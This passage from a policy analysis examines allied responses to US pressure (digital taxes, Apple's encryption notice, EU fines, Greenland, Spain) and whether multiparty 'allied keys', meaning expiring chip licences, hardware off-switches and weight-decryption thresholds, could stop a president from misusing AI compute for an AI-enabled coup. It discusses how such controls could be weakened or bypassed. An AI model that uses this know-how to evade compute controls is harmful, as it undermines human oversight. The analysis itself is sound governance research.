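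Canada agreed to drop its digital services tax within two days of a US tariff threat. The tax took 3% of what large technology companies earned from Canadian users above a threshold. Companies owed the first payment on 30 June 2025, for revenue going back to 2022. On 27 June Trump ended trade talks over the tax and said he would announce a new tariff on Canada within a week. On 29 June the government said it would repeal the tax and cancelled the next day's collection. It included the repeal in its budget bill that November.

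Washington could not repeal a Canadian tax itself, so it had to rely entirely on the threat of tariffs. Canada's parliamentary budget office had expected the tax to raise C$7.2 billion over five years, or about C$1.4 billion a year. Canada sold about C$550 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, roughly three quarters of its exports. A tariff that cut those sales by even 1% would have cost Canadian exporters about C$5.5 billion a year, roughly four times the tax's expected annual revenue.

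The concession gave Canada little security. Talks resumed, but on 1 August Trump raised the tariff on many Canadian goods from 25% to 35%, and in October he broke off the talks again over a television advertisement. An ally watching this might conclude that giving way invites further demands, which would raise r, the loss of reputation in the decision rule.

Britain has held out for longer. Since 2020 it has taken 2% of the revenue that large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. The UK government's *Digital services tax review report* says Britain introduced the tax because international rules generally let a country tax a foreign company's profits only if they come from physical activity there. The tax raised over £800 million in the 2024–25 financial year, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Studies Global Deal on Digital Taxes by 2027 Amid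 OECD Delays* (2025).

City AM's *Big Tech pays up as Reeves keeps digital tax* reported that British ministers decided in November 2025 to keep the digital services tax until countries agreed on a global replacement. Weeks later Washington paused the Tech Prosperity Deal, a technology pact the two countries had announced in September, according to City AM's *Digital Services Tax*. The timing makes the tax a likely reason for the pause, though the two governments were also arguing about other trade issues.

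In April 2026 Trump threatened Britain with a "big tariff", according to Lacey's *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious* (2026), written for the campaign group Tax Justice UK. On 26 June he threatened a 100% tariff over digital taxes, but reports differed on which countries he meant. Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* described a threat to EU countries that were planning new taxes, while Associated Press' *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that impose digital services tax* (2026) described a broader one. By August the administration was clearly applying the threat to Britain, and warned that it was "not a bluff". The British government then signalled that it might reconsider its digital services tax, according to Ventura's *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (2026).

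Britain's change of tone is easy to understand, because British companies sold about £60 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. If a 100% tariff would cost Britain a tenth of that, or £6 billion a year, giving up £800 million in tax is cheaper once the chance of the tariff passes about 13%. This calculation leaves out the harm to ministers' reputation and the political damage at home, both of which were real. On 21 September campaigners urged the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to keep the tax and extend it to AI companies, in a letter published in Tax Justice UK's *Don't cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026). At that point ministers had still not withdrawn the tax.

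Fear of Washington may also have stopped Britain from adopting a different tax. Burnham had promised higher property taxes on out-of-town warehouses, but his chancellor ruled them out. *Warehouse tax 'dropped over fears of Trump trade war'* (Armstrong, 2026) reports that Allen Simpson, the head of the trade body UKHospitality, said officials had told him the White House would "look very badly" on a tax that hit Amazon. Simpson wanted the tax, and the government may have had other reasons to drop it. If he is right, Britain gave way without any public demand.

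### Britain's order to Apple

In early 2025 Britain secretly ordered Apple, in a technical capability notice, to keep the ability to read data that customers stored in iCloud. The order threatened Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the encryption keys on users' own devices so that Apple cannot read their data. Apple withdrew the feature in Britain that February (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*).

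American politicians of both parties objected that the order could expose Americans' data. In February 2025 two members of Congress suggested that Washington should reconsider its intelligence sharing with Britain if the order stood. Britain had faced much the same threat over Huawei. In July a British official told the Financial Times that Vice-President JD Vance was very annoyed about the issue and that the Home Office would "have to back down".

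On 19 August Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' protected data. But the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a new order in September that covered only British users. Two senior British officials told the newspaper that the Trump administration was no longer pressing them to withdraw the new order.

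Apple had also brought a claim in early 2025 to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about British surveillance. That claim ended because circumstances changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026 (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). On 19 November the tribunal's judges confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice, which ministers had refused to admit. The judges have not yet considered whether the notice was lawful, and expect a hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple customers outside Britain could still turn on Advanced Data Protection in late November, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

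Britain therefore seems to have given up its claim to Americans' data but kept its claim to its own residents' data. The notice is still secret, so this account depends partly on anonymous officials. If it is correct, Britain acted much as Japan did with its export controls, conceding what mattered most to Washington and keeping the rest.

Britain also used its own law to limit what an American company could tell American politicians. Two members of Congress told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the vice-president, the attorney general and their staff, but had forbidden it to discuss the matter in more detail with Congress. Allies evidently have some control beyond their own borders over American companies that want to do business with them. Congress could probably override that control by passing a law that forbade Apple to comply.

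### European enforcement against American platforms

The EU has two main laws on large online platforms. The Digital Markets Act limits how the biggest platforms can treat competitors and customers, and the Digital Services Act sets duties on illegal content and transparency. The companies with the most at stake are largely American.

In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act. On 25 August Trump threatened countries that had digital taxes or regulations with new tariffs and with restrictions on exports of American chips. Any country building AI data centres had reason to take the threat of chip restrictions seriously.

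The Commission nevertheless fined Google €2.95 billion in September under its ordinary competition law, and in December it fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. Later that month the US trade representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies, and the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the Act, from entering the United States. *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU still refused to change its position in late June 2026, when Trump made his 100% tariff threat a day after the EU ratified a trade deal with the United States.

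American pressure may still have made enforcement milder. The Digital Markets Act allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue, and Apple's fine was less than 0.2% of its revenue. The Commission also reportedly delayed the Google decision by a few days after its trade commissioner raised concerns. But regulators often begin with modest fines under a new law, and outsiders cannot know how large these fines would have been without the threats.

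### Territory and military bases

Allies have also refused some demands that had nothing to do with technology. Trump wanted the United States to own Greenland, a self-governing Danish territory, and in January 2026 he threatened Denmark and seven other European countries with tariffs, but dropped the threat within days. Denmark refused to give up the island. In September the governments reached an agreement that supplements a 1951 defence treaty (White House, *Agreement between the Government of the United States of America*, 2026). Trump said it gave the United States "permanent control over security" (CBS News, *Denmark and Greenland leaders cautiously optimistic after security deal with U.S*, 2026). Denmark and Greenland replied that they had ceded no sovereignty (The Irish Times, *Greenland and Denmark say US deal does not cede territory’s sovereignty*, 2026), and The Irish Times took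 a similar view in *Trump once vowed to ‘own’ Greenland. He settled for something far less* (2026). Spain refused to let the United States use its bases or airspace for the war against Iran. Trump ordered a halt to all trade with Spain in March 2026 and again in July, partly because of a separate dispute about military spending, but trade continued normally after the first order (Pamuk and Latona, *Trump orders halt to US trade with Spain over NATO spending, Iran*, Reuters, 2026). Calvo and Muñoz judged in *Mucho ruido y poco impacto* (2026) that his threats had made a lot of noise but had little effect.

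### Which allies held out

| Demand | Threat or punishment | Shared adversary? | Could Washington bypass the ally? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four European allies: stop pipeline deliveries, 1982 | Loss of American goods for the companies | Yes | Only enough to cause delay | Refused; Washington lifted the ban |
| European allies: stop trading with Iran, 2018 | Loss of American business for the companies | Partly | Yes, through the companies | Governments refused; most companies complied |
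| Canada: drop its digital tax, 2025 | End of trade talks and a new tariff | No | No | Gave way in two days |
| Britain: drop its order to Apple, 2025 | Diplomatic pressure; talk in Congress of less intelligence sharing | No | Probably, by passing a law that bound Apple | Apparently gave way on Americans' data only |
| Britain: drop its digital tax, 2025–26 | Paused technology pact; 100% tariff | No | No | Kept the tax until at least September 2026, but willing to reconsider |
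| EU: relax its digital laws, 2025–26 | Tariffs, chip restrictions and visa bans | No | No | Still refusing in June 2026 |
| Denmark: give up Greenland, 2025–26 | Tariffs | Partly | Only by force | Kept sovereignty; agreed to a new security deal |
| Spain: allow use of its bases, 2026 | Halt to all trade | Partly | Mostly, from bases elsewhere | Refused |

Washington's ability to bypass an ally does not explain which governments refused. Canada gave way although Washington could not bypass it, and Spain refused although American forces could fly from elsewhere. That ability matters more for what a refusal achieves. Spain kept its bases out of the war but did not prevent the war, and European governments kept their policy on Iran but lost most of their trade with it.

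Dependence on the American market fits the outcomes somewhat better. The United States buys about three quarters of Canada's goods exports, but about a sixth of Britain's and a twentieth of Spain's. Canada gave way almost immediately, Britain wavered and Spain refused. Christie and colleagues found no such pattern in countries' policies on Huawei, but few of those countries faced tariff threats over the company.

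Allies also did better when they could refuse as a group. Four governments defied the pipeline ban together, and EU members share a trade policy, so the United States cannot easily punish Spain or Denmark individually. Canada and Britain faced their tariff threats alone. But EU members also depend less on American trade than Canada does, so these cases cannot show whether group action or lower dependence made the difference.

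The credibility of the US threat probably mattered more than a shared adversary. European governments defied Washington over the Soviet Union, which they feared, while Canada gave way over a tax that had nothing to do with an adversary. Trump had already imposed tariffs on Canada when he threatened another, whereas he had ordered a halt to trade with Spain and nothing had happened.

Eight cases can support only very tentative conclusions. Five yes-or-no factors can combine in 32 ways, so eight cases leave at least 24 combinations untested. Seven of the disputes involve the same president, and several are unfinished. The list also leaves out quiet concessions such as the one Simpson described. Britain's January 2020 refusal on Huawei and Dutch opposition to the MATCH Act would add two refusals. But Britain's lasted only six months, and the Dutch have not yet had to defy a law.

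## Would an allied key hold against a determined US executive?

An allied key would give allied governments the kind of control over AI compute that Europeans had over their own turbine factories in 1982, even though most of that compute is in the United States. No one has built such a key yet, so we can judge whether it would hold only from the published designs and from how allies have responded to past American demands.

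### How the keys would work

Sastry and colleagues described multiparty control of large training runs in 2024, but thought only extreme risks could justify it. They also worried that the people holding the vetoes would gain enormous power and could block useful progress as easily as dangerous projects.

More detailed designs followed in 2025. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposed sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a small extra processor that monitors it. The processor could stop the chip from running without a current licence, and the rules could require all or a majority of a group of governments to sign each licence.

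The licence has to expire for this to work, because a chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could block a signal telling it to stop. A remote stop switch over chips in American hands would therefore have to be a permission key in practice. An ally can rely on a true stop switch only where it controls the building and can send someone to cut the power.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a version that spreads thousands of small security circuits across each chip. Each circuit generates a random number, and the licensing authority signs that number, so no one can reuse an old licence. A valid licence adds to an allowance that falls with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit stops doing its part of the chip's work. Ten thousand of these circuits would occupy less than 1% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. An attacker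 would have to disable most of them without damaging the functions they control.

These designs are still far from use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated multiparty control of training runs "speculative", the lowest of four grades, and found no prototype. Ansari also cited an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop hardware controls of this general kind, and that putting them into enough chips would take another four years.

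According to Ansari, it is also unsettled what should happen when a signatory does not respond. This could decide whether a key holds. If the system treats a missing signature as consent after a time limit, the permission key becomes a stop switch, because the signatory has to act to prevent the run.

Forethought's January 2026 plan, published as work in progress, is the most explicit about restraining the United States. Its nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Besides the kill switches and the two-thirds rule for decrypting the model weights, the plan would put half of the project's compute in the United States and half in the other founding countries.

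Without these keys, the plan's voting rules would do little to restrain Washington. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to win ordinary votes alone. Enforcing the project's agreements would require two thirds, so the United States could also block any attempt to enforce them against itself.

The key to the weights protects them only until chips decrypt them to run the model. An American government that controlled the data centre could then copy the weights. Petrie and colleagues' hardware could prevent this by letting only particular sealed chips decrypt them, but that hardware does not exist yet either.

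Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if one member of such a project becomes more authoritarian, the others can oppose it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how an established democracy might become authoritarian. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally, and would then no longer need many people to go along with a coup.

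### How many allies have to refuse

If six of the nine founding members must agree to decrypt the weights, and the United States is one of them, it needs five of its eight allies. Four refusals are therefore enough to block it. If each ally refuses with probability p and they all decide independently, the chance of a block is

P(at least 4 refusals) = Σ C(8, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)⁸⁻ⁱ, for i from 4 to 8

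where C(8, i) is the number of ways to choose i allies out of eight. At p = 50%, 163 of the 256 equally likely combinations contain at least four refusals, so the key blocks 64% of the time. At p = 30%, it blocks only 19% of the time.

A stop switch that any one ally can use alone fails only if all eight decline to use it. If each ally independently has a probability p of using it, the chance of a block is 1 − (1 − p)⁸, or 94% at p = 30%. The chance is the same for a permission key that needs every member's signature.

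| Rule | Refusals needed | Each refuses at 30%, independently | Each refuses at 50%, independently | All respond alike, 30% chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five of nine must agree | 5 | 6% | 36% | 30% |
| Six of nine must agree | 4 | 19% | 64% | 30% |
| Any one ally can block | 1 | 94% | Over 99% | 30% |

Allies would probably not decide independently. Washington could make the same threat to all eight on the same evening, and their ministers would rely on much the same intelligence and watch each other. If all eight respond alike, eight key holders are no better than one, and every rule in the table blocks 30% of the time.

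If the allies all respond alike, the single-ally switch is far weaker, but the chance of a block using the key to the weights rises from 19% to 30% at a 30% refusal rate. That block takes four refusals, which are more likely when the allies move together if each is unlikely to refuse, but less likely once the refusal rate exceeds about 40%. If the allies responded alike in half of all disputes and independently in the rest, a 30% refusal rate would give about a 25% chance of a block with the key and 62% with the switch.

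Washington could also choose which allies to press, since it needs only five of the eight to decrypt the weights and could leave the three most stubborn alone. The four allies on the list for their role in chipmaking (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) could block decryption if all four refused, and so could the four from the Five Eyes. Washington would therefore have to win over at least one ally from each group. But the large American garrisons in Japan, Germany and South Korea make the chipmaking group vulnerable to threats over defence.

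The arithmetic supports letting any one ally block, but that rule has serious drawbacks. If each of the eight allies had a 2% chance per year of using the switch by mistake or to extract a concession, at least one would do so in about 15% of years. An American president would also have to agree in advance that New Zealand alone could shut down the most valuable AI project in the world.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, considered a similar problem with rules for AI chips that several states must approve. In their basic design, the approved rules lapse after a period such as three months, and the chips lock unless every approver has signed a new version. A single state could then threaten to lock everyone's chips by refusing to sign. They suggested letting some of the approvers, or in the simplest case just one, extend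 the existing rules.

That remedy could remove the power an allied key is supposed to provide. If the United States could sign the extension alone, its allies could block new rules but not stop it from using compute under the old ones. Requiring a majority would leave them some protection, since the United States would then need four of them to sign. Aarne and Petrie expected major states to insist on a veto, because otherwise the others could combine against them. The United States would presumably also insist on being able to keep its own chips running.

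### How a key dispute would differ from past demands

Washington wanted controls on Huawei and chipmaking machines because of China, and the three main allied governments shared some of its fears. In a dispute over a key, an ally might instead fear what the United States was about to do. Complying would then do the ally much more harm (a higher c), so refusal should be more likely. But an American president would almost certainly say that delay would let China win, and some allies would believe it. Even if China were not part of the dispute, an ally might still comply, as Canada did when it gave way over its digital tax.

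In a dispute over American domestic politics, allies would have to decide whether to obstruct what might still be the lawful US government, a question that none of the earlier demands raised. For example, a president contesting an election result might want the model's help to "restore order". Allied governments would probably hesitate if the facts were unclear. If the president's conduct was blatantly unlawful, many Americans would oppose him too, and he might find it harder to carry out threats against allies who sided with Congress or the courts.

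Past compliance mostly cost allies money, and not much of it. An ally would surely resist harder to protect its safety than to protect a few percent of ASML's sales. But Washington could also threaten far worse, such as withdrawing military protection. Under the basic decision rule, c(1 − b) < p·h + v, the ally makes the same choice if v is zero and both c and h become ten times larger. Higher stakes favour refusal only if they raise the ally's loss from complying by more than they raise the expected punishment.

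Allies also had months, and sometimes more than a year, to respond to the earlier demands. A dispute over a training run might allow similar time, because the most capable models take months to train (Belfield 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). But a dispute over the use of a finished model could be over in hours. In 2025 Aarne and Petrie did not find it particularly plausible that anyone could gain a decisive advantage that quickly, though AI has advanced considerably since then.

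A short dispute would help an ally with a permission key, since it would only have to wait, and tariffs and troop withdrawals do little damage overnight. But one threat, losing access to American AI, could work immediately. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) warned that the United States could degrade or cut off AI services that other countries rely on. An ally whose hospitals and banks ran on American models might not be able to wait even a day.

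If the allied key is a stop switch, a short dispute favours Washington, because someone has to notice what the compute is being used for, reach the prime minister and persuade the government to act before it is too late.

Expiring licences might also take effect too slowly. A chip whose licence has two months left will keep running whatever the allies do. Petrie suggested licences lasting days, so that a network failure would not shut down chips. Even these would probably outlast a confrontation that took hours. Allies could issue shorter licences, but an ordinary fault might then stop a data centre.

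Allies could have refused US demands in 2020 and 2023 by doing nothing, much as the holder of a permission key could, but they complied. Britain could have kept its January policy, and the Netherlands and Japan could have left their export rules unchanged. Inaction did delay their compliance, by about 14 months in the Dutch case, and the Dutch are still putting off most of what Washington wants on servicing. This suggests that an ally holding a permission key could resist more easily in a brief crisis than under months of pressure over a training run.

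Allies would have less room to comply only partly with a US demand under a key than they did under export controls, because the model either runs or it doesn't. They might keep some room if they could approve a smaller run or require safety tests first. Petrie's licences would allow that, since each one adds only a set amount to the chip's allowance.

### What one act of compliance reveals

Past compliance should make an observer less confident that an ally is independent. How much less depends on how often an independent ally would have complied anyway. The following numbers are illustrative, and no one has measured the real ones.

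Suppose there is a 50% chance that an ally is independent. Independent allies comply with demands like those of 2020 and 2023 60% of the time, often because they agree with them. Pliant allies comply 95% of the time. After one act of compliance, the chance that the ally is independent is

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.3 / 0.775 = 39%

If the ally later refuses a demand, the estimate rises sharply. Independent allies refuse 40% of the time and pliant ones only 5%, so the new figure is

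(0.387 × 0.4) / (0.387 × 0.4 + 0.613 × 0.05) = 83%

One refusal is stronger evidence than one act of compliance because pliant allies rarely refuse. But the refusal has to carry serious consequences for the ally. If pliant allies would refuse 30% of the time when the consequences are minor, the same refusal raises the estimated probability that an ally is independent only from 39% to 46%. Dutch letters to Congress about the MATCH Act are closer to this low-risk kind of refusal.

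The result also depends on how one counts the cases. Britain refused in January 2020 and complied in July. The estimate is 83% if these count as two separate decisions, regardless of their order, and 39% if the whole episode counts as a single act of compliance. It is impossible to tell from the historical record which count is right, but the American chip rule had changed the facts by July, which is a reason to treat the decisions separately.

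An ally's independence matters more in a dispute over the key than these compliance rates suggest, because we assume the ally would think Washington was wrong. Suppose independent allies would then refuse 90% of the time and pliant ones still only 5%. An ally with a 39% chance of being independent would refuse about 38% of the time, and one with an 83% chance about 76% of the time. The refusal rates of 30% and 50% in the blocking table are therefore reasonable guesses, but only guesses, for allies with a mixed record.

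### What allies could threaten in return

The Netherlands has ASML's EUV machines, which the United States cannot soon replace. Forethought suggests that allies in the chip supply chain could threaten to withhold these machines or AI chips from the United States, or to supply China instead. It considers such threats far from likely now, but expects governments to behave very differently if they fear that another country's superintelligence will leave them powerless.

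Belfield also argued that allies whom the United States had shut out of a joint AI project could start their own, with Dutch and East Asian chipmaking, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. That possibility might persuade Washington to include them. But East Asian allies rely on the United States for defence against China, and Belfield doubted that they could replace American protection if Washington threatened to withdraw it.

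An embargo on ASML's machines would also work slowly, because chip factories would keep using the machines they have and American data centres would keep using their existing chips. Ending maintenance would do damage sooner, but TSMC makes its most advanced chips in Taiwan, so the Dutch would have to hurt Taiwan to pressure Washington. The United States could retaliate by withholding the machines' American-made light sources.

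ASML is therefore more useful for deterring American punishment than for stopping a particular use of AI. Suppose complying would do the Netherlands 10 units of harm, the punishment Washington threatens would do 40, and Washington cannot bypass the key. If there is a 30% chance that Washington would carry out the threat, the expected harm from refusing is 12, so the Dutch comply. If fear of losing ASML's machines lowers that chance to 20%, the expected harm falls to 8 and they refuse.

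It is hard to know whether any ally has made such a threat, since a private warning might leave no public trace. The public Dutch campaign against the MATCH Act has relied mainly on visits, letters and appeals to partnership, although the bill targets ASML's business.

Allies have much less leverage from the compute they already host. Abecassis and colleagues put American AI compute in October 2025 at the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips, and that of the other G7 countries combined at 79,000. If those countries had switched off all of theirs, the G7 total would have fallen by about 7%. Forethought's plan to put half of the project's compute outside the United States would greatly increase that leverage, which is a reason to expect the United States to resist it.

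### The case that keys would hold

A key could give allies direct control of the activity in dispute, which they had in 1982 but lacked over Iran. This is most plausible for data centres on their own territory, where a government needs a few officials who can cut the power, not a new kind of chip. The United States could stop those officials only by bribery, sabotage or force.

The allies would also have a stronger reason to refuse than they have ever had. Britain rejected an American demand in January 2020 because its experts disagreed with the US about the security of phone masts. At least one ally would very likely refuse if its experts thought a president was about to gain unchecked power over the world, and one refusal would be enough under a rule that lets any ally block.

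A key might also deter a leader from seizing power without anyone using it. Davidson and colleagues point out that leaders may consider seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity, and a key that might block them makes the opportunity less clear.

Aarne and Petrie's model of when states break an AI agreement helps show how reliable the key would have to be. A state gets a payoff of 1 if everyone keeps to the agreement. If it defects, its expected payoff is W × (1 − D) × q, where W is the value of winning the race for AI, D is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and q is the defector's chance of winning if it doesn't. They used 1.5 for W and 10% for D as reasonable values.

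The model was designed for two rival powers, but it can be adapted to the United States and its allies. Without keys, the United States would very likely win, so let q be 95%. Defecting is then worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 1.28, which is better than 1. Now suppose a key blocks the attempt with probability k, and a blocked president ends up with nothing. The payoff becomes 1.28 × (1 − k), which falls below 1 once k passes 22%. A key with a 30% chance of working would therefore deter him, even though it would probably fail if he tried.

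This result depends on how much the president would lose by failing and how much he values dominance. If being blocked left him with 0.5, the key would need to work more than 36% of the time to deter him. If being blocked returned him to where he started, no key would deter him, because he would lose nothing by trying. A president who valued dominance at 3 would accept the risk unless the key had at least a 61% chance of working, even if failure left him with nothing. In this model, a key is therefore least likely to deter the presidents who most need restraining.

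### The case that keys would fail

A determined president would probably weaken the allies' keys before a crisis. He could move compute outside the project, replace the people who guard the data centres, or demand an exemption for military work. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. Each step might look too minor to justify shutting down the world's leading AI project, and by the time the danger was obvious, the allies might be able to shut down very little of it.

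The hardware would also be hardest to defend against the United States. Petrie's design is meant mainly to stop a secret private project with about $1 billion from unlocking chips without authorisation. A state that holds the chips and openly tries to unlock them is a greater threat, and American companies design most of these chips. Petrie and colleagues noted that states able to produce chips could gradually leave an agreement by making new ones without the controls.

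If allies expect Washington to bypass the key, they have less reason to accept the consequences of refusing. A president with a second set of chips that the key did not control could tell each ally that if it refused, it would delay him by a few weeks and lose his protection.

The United States may never agree to give its allies strong keys. After the Second World War, it denied Britain and Canada access to the atomic bomb, although both had contributed scientists and research. Belfield expected the United States to be the main decision-maker in any joint project, with the computing clusters on American soil and its allies limited to consultation and the right to leave. Allies with so little control could object to a president's actions but not stop them.

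These arguments are much stronger for compute in the United States than for compute abroad. An American government could eventually replace data centres in Britain or Japan, but it would first have to build new ones and find power and chips for them. If half of the leading project's compute were on allied soil, an allied government could delay a president for months, even if it expected to lose in the end.
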